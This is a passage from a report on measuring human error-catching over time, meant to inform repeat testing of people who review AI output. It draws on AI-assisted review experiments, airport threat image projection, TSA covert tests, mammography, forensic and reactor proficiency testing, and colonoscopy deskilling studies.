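People and tools can also miss the same error because neither has the information needed to catch it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests of AI reviewers on functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. For bugs that required knowing an unstated convention of the field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. An engineer who doesn't know the convention would probably miss the same bugs, and adding an AI reviewer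 from another company might not help.

When a team measures how well people catch errors with a tool's help, it can check how much people rely on the tool by separately reporting their catch rate for errors the tool missed. If that rate falls while the overall rate rises, people are relying on the tool more than the overall rate suggests.

### Why the results do not form a trend

The experiments span several years, so it is tempting to arrange their results by date.

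| Study | Judges | Errors | Time per item | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Paid workers | Deliberate flaws in summaries | No limit | 27% alone, 45% with AI criticisms |
| Wen and colleagues, 2024 | Computing students | Wrong programs | 10 minutes | 70% before training, 52% after |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | People recruited online | Wrong answers to specialist questions | About 7 minutes | 38% while chatting with the model |

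These figures rise sharply by 2024 and then fall, but they don't establish that people's ability to catch AI errors changed in the same way, because the judges, models, tasks and kinds of error differed between studies. The definition of a catch also differed. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers had to describe a particular flaw, which they were very unlikely to do by guessing. In the 2025 experiment, participants had to choose the right answer from two, so random guessing would have caught 50% of the errors, which is more than the participants caught.

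The catch rate also varies widely within single studies. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training the model changed it by 18 to 24 points, with the same judges and time limits. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, AI criticisms changed it by 18 points. Differences this large would hide a decline of two points a year in reviewers' own ability.

Repeating one of these experiments would be more informative than running a new one. Saunders and colleagues published their misleading summaries, the intended flaws and the AI criticisms, so their experiment is a good candidate. The new reviewers would have to come from a similar source and work under the same instructions, again without a time limit. Reviewers who get AI help would have to see the original criticisms instead of a current model's. The new scorers should also score some of the 2022 responses, to check that they apply the same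 standard as the original scorers. The organisers would have to stop reviewers from using AI on their own, which was hardly a concern in 2022. Recchia and colleagues banned it and had their freelancers record their screens.

The repeat would also need to be larger. The original catch rates have a standard error of about five percentage points, so with two rounds of that size, any change smaller than about 14 points could be chance. Each round would need about 340 reviews to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 37%.

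Retesting the same people would show whether individuals had changed, but they might remember the items. To avoid this, the organisers could divide the items into two sets, give each half of the people a different set, and swap the sets in the next round. They would also have to confirm who did the work, since at least one of Recchia and colleagues' freelancers passed the task to someone else.

The organisers could mix stored outputs from an old AI system with outputs from a new one, without telling reviewers which is which. The difference between reviewers' results on the old and new outputs in the same round would show whether errors had become harder to catch. Any change in results on the stored outputs since the last round would show whether the reviewers had changed.

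## Planted threats in airport baggage screening

Airports have been planting test items in live work for more than twenty years. In this method, called threat image projection, screeners checking X-ray images of luggage regularly see bags that appear to contain a gun or a bomb but don't. Screeners at one European airport responded to about 1.2 million of these projections in four years, far more responses than any of the experiments on code or manuscripts collected.

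The software picks a passenger's bag at random, takes a stored X-ray image of a weapon from a library of about a thousand, and merges it into the image of the bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and a message shows whether the software added it. If it did, the weapon disappears and the screener checks the bag again. If not, colleagues search the bag. A screener who lets an added weapon through, or takes too long, gets a message about the miss. The software logs every hit and miss under the screener's user name.

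Many airports follow a European Union rule for screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). These screeners must take extra training and pass a test on interpreting X-ray images before they return to the job.

Projection is also meant to improve screening. It shows screeners weapons more often, to counter the low-prevalence effect, and gives them feedback they almost never get from real weapons. The catch rate is therefore measured on screeners who expect to see a weapon every few dozen bags. The projected weapon exists only on the screen, so nobody has to remove it afterward, as they would a fault planted in software.

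For cabin baggage, the log has no usable false-alarm rate, because a screener who presses the button when there is no projection may have found a real weapon or an oversized bottle of shampoo. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that the rate of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% among 333 screeners. If all of them were false alarms, two screeners who each caught 88% of projections would get the same score from the airport, even if one had a false-alarm rate of 2% and a d′ of 3.2 and the other had a false-alarm rate of 19% and a d′ of 2.1.

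Hold baggage screening avoids this problem. The screeners often sit away from the passengers and never see the bags, so the software can show them prepared images of whole bags. Half of the prepared bags in Hofer and Schwaninger's study were harmless, which let the researchers measure false alarms.

### How realistic the projections look

If screeners can tell projections from real weapons, their scores are a poor measure of security. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projections from their own airport, where the average catch rate was 88%. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some of these contained an artifact, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or one that lay at an odd angle among neatly packed items. Others showed a scenario that no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

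Screeners found an artifact or an unrealistic scenario in 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of projections onto bags and suitcases. A full bag has many overlapping objects, so a weapon can plausibly lie almost anywhere in it.

Unrealistic weapons are probably easier to catch, so the 88% probably overstates how well screeners would detect real ones. A later experiment suggests that artifacts raised that figure only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same 600 images, with and without the weapons, in a simulated task. Bad alignment made screeners about 6.5 percentage points less likely to miss a weapon, while bad placement had no clear effect. Without any badly aligned weapons, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead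 of 11.7%.

That calculation leaves out implausible scenarios, which were more common than either kind of artifact. It also assumes that screeners are still searching for weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some might learn to search for artifacts instead, which would keep their scores high while they missed real threats.

As with planted faults in code, easy projections distort comparisons between years mainly if their share of all projections changes. For example, if a new rule made passengers take more items out of their bags, more projections would appear in trays, and the catch rate could rise even if the screeners had not improved.

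### How many projections a score needs

An airport that retrains low scorers needs to know whether a low score comes from a weak screener or an unlucky run of hard images. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between screeners, so it is 0 if the scores are pure chance and 1 if chance plays no part. The usual advice is a minimum of 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual.

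Hofer and Schwaninger estimated reliability by correlating screeners' catch rates on odd and even days. The correlation for cabin baggage was only 0.33 after seven months, while for hold baggage it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The cabin screeners caught nearly all the planted threats, so their scores hardly differed. The prepared images for hold baggage were harder, and each bomb always appeared in the same position in the same bag, so chance affected the scores less.

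These results are in months, but screeners see different numbers of projections in a month. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), counted the projections themselves. They analysed the results of 728 cabin screeners at one European airport from July 2015 to June 2019. Reliability rose with the number of projections as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

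kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table shows how many projections each screener needed in a half-year.

| Reliability | Needed in the first half-year | Needed in the last half-year | Screeners with too few in the last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

The numbers doubled because the screeners' scores had become more alike. The measurement error shrank, but the differences between screeners shrank faster as the average catch rate passed 90%.

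Engineers who review code would see far fewer planted errors than the screeners did. Suppose each of 50 engineers reviews 500 changes in half a year, and one change in 50 contains a planted error. Each engineer would then see ten, and their individual catch rates would have a reliability of only about 0.2, even if engineers differ as much as the screeners did at first. But the group would see 500 planted errors in total, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its overall catch rate from 80% to 72%.

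### A rising score with several explanations

The average catch rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because the airport recorded about 150,000 projections per half-year. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons in general or had become familiar with the ones in the library.

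The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. If it replaced no more than that, at least 60% of the images stayed the same over the four years. An average screener saw 345 projections per half-year, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Someone who stayed for all four years would have seen each image only once or twice, but each weapon about five times, because the libraries showed each weapon from four angles. These exposures seem too few for screeners to memorise images, but they may be enough for them to learn what kinds of weapon to expect.

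The average could also have risen because of which screeners joined and left, since no more than 500 of the 728 worked there in any half-year. The airport could have investigated both possibilities by comparing catch rates for new and old images, and by reporting separately on screeners who stayed throughout.

Normal maintenance of the image library makes trends harder to interpret. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%, so that scores can again distinguish between screeners. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for screening at about 440 US airports, also replaces images that screeners nearly always catch, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

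Suppose screeners catch 90% of projections overall and 99% of the easiest fifth. If the airport replaces that fifth with images they catch 79% of the time, the overall catch rate falls to 86%, even though no screener has gotten worse. The airport can still track the trend by reporting results for the unchanged images separately.

### Tests with real objects

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint without the screeners knowing it is a test. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' projection scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which the item was in a bag. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

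Projection scores therefore predict how well people find real objects, at least at this airport. Earlier evidence was mixed. Mitroff and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

The 79% is not necessarily the catch rate for real weapons, because it depends on how well the testers hid things. Tests had three levels of difficulty, and the odds of finding an item at the middle and hardest levels were about a third and an eighth of the odds at the easiest. These ratios are uncertain because the airport's quality team reassessed each test's difficulty after learning the result.

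Projections and covert tests also cover different parts of the job. Suppose screeners at the X-ray machine flag 90% of bombs in bags, but the officers who search the flagged bags find only 70% of those. The projection score is 90%, but the checkpoint stops 63% of the bombs. A software company has the same gap if its reviewers flag a seeded fault but nobody checks that the author fixes it.

Buser and colleagues mention another reason to keep running covert tests. If the only weapons screeners see are projections, they may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that there was no projection in it.

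The best-known covert tests took place in the United States in 2015, when auditors working for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security tried to get test items through checkpoints at eight airports. The auditors had no special training in getting past security. Roth (2015), the inspector general, told Congress in *TSA* that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport. He attributed the failures to technology and procedures as well as human error.

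According to GAO, the auditors hid inoperable handguns and simulated explosives on their bodies. Items carried on the body don't appear in X-ray images of bags, so screeners with perfect projection scores could have failed every test.

The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. The unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), lists weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures and mentions eight recommendations, but the failure rate is classified.

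The failure rates reported in the press are unofficial. McHugh (2017), in *TSA Screening Undercover Report*, put the rate at about 80% for 2017, based on an insider who had spoken to ABC News. IFSEC Global, a trade publication, put it at 95% for 2015 and called the change a dramatic improvement.

Even if both figures are right, they don't show that screeners improved. The official summaries omit whether the auditors hid the same items in the same ways both times, and the European results show how much difficulty affects detection. Both rates also cover the whole checkpoint, so better scanners or procedures could have produced the change.

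### The same tests run by different people

TSA also ran its own covert tests, about 6,500 a year, and mostly left them to staff at the airports. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The contractor's tests came later, so this comparison alone cannot rule out that screeners had become worse in the meantime.

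TSA then set up a better comparison, which GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes. Airport staff and visiting teams from headquarters ran the same test scenarios in the same six-month periods. GAO analysed about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. In all three periods, checkpoint screeners detected fewer items when headquarters ran the test, whether the item was in a bag or on the tester's body. The differences exceeded TSA's limit for acceptable data, although they generally narrowed towards the end.

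GAO included airport-run tests from anywhere in the country, while headquarters teams visited fewer airports, so the choice of airports may explain part of the difference. But GAO's observations suggest that many screeners knew when their own colleagues were testing them. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener told GAO that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every airport-run test that GAO watched, but failed many headquarters-run tests.

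The tests also varied in difficulty. Headquarters sent instructions and some of the materials, but about 80 local teams had to buy the remaining parts and assemble the test items themselves. TSA officials acknowledged that differences in parts and assembly could make an item easier or harder to detect.

For checked baggage, the two groups' results were close enough to meet TSA's standard. GAO does not explain why. Screeners of checked baggage may have had fewer clues, since they do not watch the tester walk through a checkpoint.

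TSA had been reporting the airport-run results, the less trustworthy of the two sets, to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of screeners' performance. In 2018 it began to judge airport security directors partly on how closely their results matched those of headquarters. This gives directors a reason to keep their tests secret from screeners, but they could also narrow the gap by warning screeners about visits from headquarters. One TSA office that ran separate tests made such warnings less useful by testing several checkpoints at once and then leaving.

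Outside testers sometimes produce higher scores than internal ones. TSA also gives screeners an annual skills test, which they know about in advance. Pass rates dipped in 2010 when TSA staff replaced an outside contractor as examiners, and officials told GAO that the staff had scored the test less flexibly. Pass rates rose by a similar amount in 2015, after TSA spread the test over the year and allowed practice runs. Someone who saw only the pass rates might have concluded that screeners' skills had declined and then recovered.

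TSA wanted to know why screeners failed as well as how often. After each failed covert test, testers had to choose one of three causes: the screener did not know the procedure, performed it badly or did not treat it as important enough. Several testers told GAO that they used one of these causes as a default when they had ruled out the other two. A rise in failures assigned to that cause could therefore simply mean that testers were finding failures harder to explain.

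### Missing data and secret results

TSA's projection records could have shown a national trend, but many were missing. Airports had to submit their results every month, yet nearly 14% of them submitted none in 2013. Some had bought new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the projection software, so they switched it off for long periods. At others, staff had to copy the results by hand from older machines. TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported.

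The gaps varied with airport size. By 2014, all the airports in the two largest categories were reporting, while the share of small airports that did not report had generally grown. If screeners at small and large airports score differently, this change in which airports reported would have changed the national average even if screeners' performance had stayed the same. GAO judged the data too incomplete to describe national trends.

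TSA had not analysed the data it did receive for national trends, because it saw projection mainly as a tool for local managers. Managers at all ten airports that GAO contacted used the scores to decide who needed training. A system can therefore be useful to managers for years without anyone finding out whether screeners are improving. TSA agreed in 2016 to start analysing the national data.

A change of equipment can interrupt a series of measurements even when the records are complete. Buser and colleagues had to leave out results from new screening systems the airport was trying out. A software company that replaces its review tool could similarly lose the ability to compare results over time, unless it runs both tools on the same seeded errors for a while.

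Most of the American results are secret. The public does not know how many projections US screeners catch, what minimum score they need, how often they fail covert tests or how far the results of airport and headquarters staff differed. TSA has a good reason for the secrecy, since a published failure rate would help an attacker judge the chance of success. An AI developer can usually publish its reviewers' catch rate with less risk.

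In the one official comparison over time in Roth's testimony, covert tests of checked baggage in 2014 found that screening had not improved since a 2009 report, despite more than $550 million of investment. Outsiders cannot check whether the two rounds of tests were equally hard. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that the inspector general again found weaknesses in screeners' performance, procedures and equipment in another round of covert tests of checked baggage. The results and all three recommendations are secret.

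## Recurring proficiency tests in medicine, forensics and nuclear power

Most American airport test results are secret, but researchers have published eight consecutive yearly averages from a British test for people who read breast-screening mammograms. That test is declared, meaning the readers know they are taking it. In a blind test, people think they are doing ordinary work. At a forensic laboratory in Houston, for example, colleagues send analysts mock cases that the analysts take to be real. Either kind of test could be a model for testing human reviewers of AI every year, but only if scores from different years are comparable.

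### Breast-screening readers

PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) has run for more than 30 years, and every reader in the UK's screening programme must take part. Sets of 60 cases are available twice a year, according to *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023). Readers get feedback on each case at the end of the set, and later see how they compare with readers nationally.

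*A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test* (Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers build a set of test cases. The cases come from ordinary screening, and ten radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, judge whether they are suitable. Biopsies confirm the cancers. A case counts as normal only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, is also normal. This makes the answer key reliable, but an AI developer that waited three years to confirm its answers would be testing its engineers on the mistakes of models it no longer used.

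The organisers look for readers who score far below their colleagues, and may suggest further training. Because this standard depends on the average score, the organisers would flag about as many people as before if every reader's catch rate fell by ten points.

Michalopoulou and colleagues published the averages for readers in England. The table gives the results per breast, with 120 breasts in each set.

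| Year | Breasts with cancer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22 | 91.3% | 16.7% |
| 2016 | 32 | 86.0% | 16.0% |
| 2017 | 34 | 86.3% | 16.1% |
| 2018 | 39 | 92.2% | 14.0% |
| 2019 | 41 | 85.0% | 21.2% |
| 2020 | 29 | 94.9% | 21.1% |
| 2021 | 28 | 89.8% | 17.7% |
| 2022 | 16 | 92.1% | 13.8% |

These figures do not show whether readers improved, because each set contains different cases. Michalopoulou and colleagues write that absolute differences between years are "of little value". Suppose the share of readers who catch a cancer has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across cancers. The average for a set of 29 cancers would then vary by about 3.7 points just because of which cancers the organisers picked. The catch rates in the table vary by about 3.6 points. Testing more readers would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number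 of cancers.

Michalopoulou and colleagues nevertheless argue that readers had become too ready to flag cases by the 2020 test, partly because they had less live practice. The test took place during the COVID-19 lockdown, when screening had largely stopped. But the false-alarm rate was the same in 2020 as in 2019, and only the catch rate rose. Readers who kept the same standard but happened to get cancers that were easier to spot would have produced the same change.

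Turnover can also lower the average even when no individual reader gets worse. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, Chen (2016) reported that 59 newcomers caught 72% of cancers, while 726 experienced readers caught 86% on the same cases. Including the newcomers lowered the average by about one percentage point.

Taking a test can also change how readers judge cases. In October 2021 the organisers offered an optional set designed to reduce false alarms. Chen and colleagues compared the regular tests that 317 readers took before and after this set, and found that the readers flagged significantly fewer cases in the later test. The cases differed between the regular tests, so the optional set may not explain the whole drop.

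Official guidance in *Breast screening* calls for a yearly comparison of readers' test results with their real screening results. For 452 readers in England, the correlation between the two was 0.18 for cancer detection and 0.15 for how often they flagged cases. A strong correlation was impossible because a reader with the minimum workload for that comparison would find only about 35 cancers in three years. With so few cancers, chance alone would make detection rates vary by about 1.3 per 1,000 women, and the actual variation between readers was 1.55. The test does provide some information about individuals, since readers with a very low score on at least one test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the others.

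Researchers have also used the sets to compare readers with AI. Radiology Business reports that in an early comparison on 120 examinations, 552 readers caught 90% of cancers and an AI system caught 91%, with about as many false alarms. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with 1,258 readers on ten sets, with funding from the system's developer, Lunit. The AI and the average reader flagged similar shares of the breasts with cancer (88.7% and 87.5%), but the AI wrongly flagged 12.6% of the other breasts and the average reader 20.8%. Readers may flag more freely in a test, where no woman has to come back for a biopsy, so the difference in false alarms could be smaller in real screening.

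When Taib and colleagues also required the mark to be in the right place, the readers' catch rate fell to 83.2% and the AI's to 87.5%. Some of the readers' apparent catches were in the right breast but the wrong spot. One unchanged version of the AI read all ten sets, so its scores could help compare years by showing which sets were harder, provided that the same cancers are hard for AI and for people.

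### Cervical smears

The United States tests everyone who reads cervical smears, which are slides of cells used to look for early signs of cancer. Under regulations from 1992, each person takes a yearly test of ten slides and needs at least 90% to pass. People who fail must take further tests, and those who keep failing must stop reading smears until they have retrained.

Ten slides are too few to judge one person. If all slides counted equally, someone who classifies 95% of slides correctly in the long run would have a 9% chance of failing, and someone who classifies 80% correctly would have a 38% chance of passing. The national pass rate is less affected by luck. If everyone's accuracy fell from 95% to 92%, the pass rate would fall from about 91% to 81%. But slightly harder slides would have the same effect, so the pass rate shows a trend in skill only if slide difficulty stays constant.

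The Cytopathology Education and Technology Consortium, a group of professional organisations, criticised the programme in 2006 in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*. It wanted less frequent tests, a different grading scheme, and tests of whole laboratories instead of individuals. It also wanted the test to include the computer-assisted screening tools that laboratories were adopting. Without these tools, the test measures unaided detection, even for people who use them every day.

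The consortium also called for stricter validation and continuous monitoring of the slides. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* reports that the College of American Pathologists validates each reference slide by having at least three expert referees examine it and then at least 20 participants try it out. Twenty readings are enough to identify a slide that most people misread, but they give only a rough estimate of a slide's difficulty. If 80% of people read a slide correctly, the standard error is about nine percentage points.

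### Mock cases in a forensic laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center began sending its analysts mock cases in 2015, in addition to the declared tests it needs for accreditation. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman et al., 2019) describes how a separate quality division prepares the mock cases. Its staff invent a suspect, obtain a real police case number and pack the evidence as the police would. They then take it to the police property room, where it enters the normal workflow. The request for analysis appears to come from a real officer, who has agreed to this and gets a warning in case an analyst calls with questions. By 2018 the laboratory aimed to make mock cases about 5% of each section's work.

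The quality division submitted 973 test cases up to the end of 2018, and analysts completed 901 of them. Examiners knew about the exercise in 40 of the completed cases. Analysts recognised 51 of the cases that were meant to be blind, or about 6%. Most of the recognised cases involved drugs (31 of 284 completed drug cases), but analysts recognised a slightly higher share of firearms cases (3 of 25). Clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer, fingerprints that were "too good", and a gun from the laboratory's own collection.

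Analysts receive a gift card for correctly reporting that a case is a mock, and pay a dollar if the case turns out to be real. These reports give the laboratory a count of how often analysts recognise a test, which most testers lack. According to Hundl and colleagues, the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Some analysts may not have reported their suspicions, so the 6% recognition rate is a minimum.

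The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory. In one case, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated the sample. Two other cases exposed weaknesses in procedures, which the laboratory then changed. In one, an analyst captured only parts of some text messages from a phone. In the other, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination.

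If the mock cases were as hard as real ones, no errors in 901 cases would make a true error rate above about 0.3% unlikely. The forensic biology section had completed only 16 cases, so the same calculation would make only rates above about 17% unlikely. The tests also cannot show improvement after a perfect record.

The laboratory deliberately made many of its firearms cases difficult. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 cases up to June 2021, in which examiners judged whether the same gun had fired different bullets or cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match. But in 40% of comparisons they answered "inconclusive" when a definite answer existed, including 74% of those where the items came from different guns. Whether these answers count as misses depends on the scoring rule. The laboratory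 accepts "inconclusive" if the marks are too poor to support a conclusion.

The share of inconclusive answers has room to rise or fall, but it depends heavily on the type of evidence. It was 62% for bullets and 22% for cartridge cases. If bullets went from half to three-quarters of the comparisons, the overall share would rise from 42% to 52% even if the examiners performed the same. Early on, staff also did not consistently record which gun they had used, so nobody can fully reconstruct how hard the older cases were. They lost the answer key for 12 comparisons, in some cases because their invisible ink had rubbed off the bullets.

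### Declared and blind tests of the same laboratories

Houston's results do not show how much better analysts do when they know about a test, but a 1977 study of medical laboratories by LaMotte and colleagues provides more direct evidence. The laboratories received some samples they knew were tests and other, blind samples that resembled routine work. Hundl and colleagues report that both false positives and false negatives were more frequent on the blind samples.

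*Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* compared results from declared tests at 188 laboratories in New York State with routine identifications of the same kinds of fungi from patients. Error rates were similar for the most familiar yeast but significantly higher in routine work for several other common fungi. The laboratories' knowledge that they were being tested may not explain the whole difference, since the test samples were ideal specimens and patients' samples often are not.

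A declared test could still reveal a trend if the gap between declared and blind results stayed the same. But the gap may change, because penalties for wrong answers encourage laboratories to take extra care with test samples, according to the New York study. If a regulator increased the penalties, declared scores could rise even if the quality of routine work did not. Running a small blind test alongside the declared one would show whether this had happened.

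*Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes how the US Centers for Disease Control sent staff to laboratories that had problems with mailed tests. The staff used samples with known contents to trace the source of the errors, which cannot be identified from a score alone.

### Reactor operators

US law requires nuclear reactor operators to practise regularly as well as take tests. To keep an active licence at a power reactor, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

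Nuclear plant operators get little practice in handling emergencies on ordinary shifts, which was Bainbridge's concern about automated plants. The standard training programme therefore has them handle simulated emergencies. They must practise some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as the failure of an automatic control system. They also take an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. If they fail, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require them to retrain before they return to duty. The Commission can also approve programmes with a different structure.

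A company could set similar minimums for people who review AI output, such as a number of changes each engineer must write or review every quarter without AI help. The reactor rules do not show how large the minimum should be, because they contain no data on how skill changes with hours worked.

These tests are also a poor basis for measuring trends. Each plant develops its own programme and normally gives its own tests, so a rise in scores could come from easier tests. A plant must record the questions, answers and results, but only has to keep them until the operator's licence is renewed. A licence lasts six years, so the early tests could be gone before anyone compares operators' performance over a decade. Under newer rules in Part 53 of the eCFR, plants must keep the records of operators' initial examinations for as long as those operators remain licensed there, which at least preserves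 a starting point for comparison.

### How the programmes compare

| Programme | Type of test | Who is assessed | Test items | After a poor result | Long-run trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERFORMS | Declared | Individuals, with national averages | New cases in each set | Review of practice or more training | Yearly averages for 2015–2022, but difficulty varies |
| US cervical smear test | Declared | Individuals | Validated slides | Retest, then retraining and limits on work | No known series adjusted for difficulty |
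| Houston mock cases | Blind | Mainly the laboratory's whole process | New cases, some deliberately hard | Review and changes to procedure | Multi-year totals only |
| Reactor operators | Declared | Individuals | Set by each plant | More training before return to duty | No national series required |

PERFORMS would need the smallest change to produce a usable trend, because it already tests hundreds of people on identical cases and keeps their answers. The organisers could repeat some old cases, known as anchor items, in each new set. Readers currently learn the answer to every case, so the organisers would have to withhold feedback on the cases they planned to reuse.

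## Workplaces observed before and after automation

Researchers can find out how automation affects people's skill by comparing how well the same people work without help before and after an automated system arrives. The recurring tests in medicine, forensics and nuclear power were not designed for this purpose. The best-known before-and-after comparison comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

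### Polish colonoscopies without AI

In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. They were in a trial that switched the system on or off by date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided procedures with the ones done before the AI was introduced.

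The study covered 19 doctors who averaged almost 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The two periods lasted about three months each, between September 2021 and March 2022. The researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to let the doctors get used to it. Before the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

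This measure is called the adenoma detection rate, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. But it can't give the doctors' catch rate, because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. If 40% of patients had one in both periods, the catch rate fell from 71% to 56%. But the detection rates would be the same if doctors caught 71% throughout and the share of patients with adenomas fell from 40% to about 32%. A software team that tracks faults found per 100 changes has this problem more severely, because a new coding agent can change the share of faulty code overnight.

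The main results also do not include a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the doctors noticed fewer growths or became more reluctant to remove doubtful ones.

### Other explanations for the fall

The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which barely affected the result, but they did not know why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, therefore suspects that some differences between the patients remained. Zhou also notes that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent looking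 for growths as they drew the camera back out. Shorter withdrawals would suggest that the doctors searched less thoroughly, which could happen without any loss of skill.

In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI, also below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. If they had come to depend on the system, the gap between their results with and without it should have been unusually wide. Their detection rate was about 13% higher with AI than without it in the same period, while an earlier randomised trial of the same system found an increase of about 20%. A change in the patients would explain why both rates in the second period were low. With so few procedures, though, the true increase could plausibly be anything from zero to more than 35%.

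Workload may have contributed too. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. Their total workload probably grew by less than that, because the study counted diagnostic colonoscopies and the suspension had freed time the centres previously spent on screening. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

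The fall was also uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. The five women accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Their first rate was unusually high, and unusually high rates tend to be lower when measured again. The same applies to the centres, where the two with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls.

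Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged most of these problems. They chose short periods so that doctors' skills would have little time to change for other reasons, but this does not remove seasonal differences or the effect of the suspended screening programme. Their explanation is that regular use of AI left doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. If so, the cause would be reduced effort more than lost skill, despite the word "deskilling" in the paper's title.

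In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may focus less on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and said better studies were needed to determine whether the effect was genuine.

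### Studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, and the researchers measured the share in which they found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

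| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

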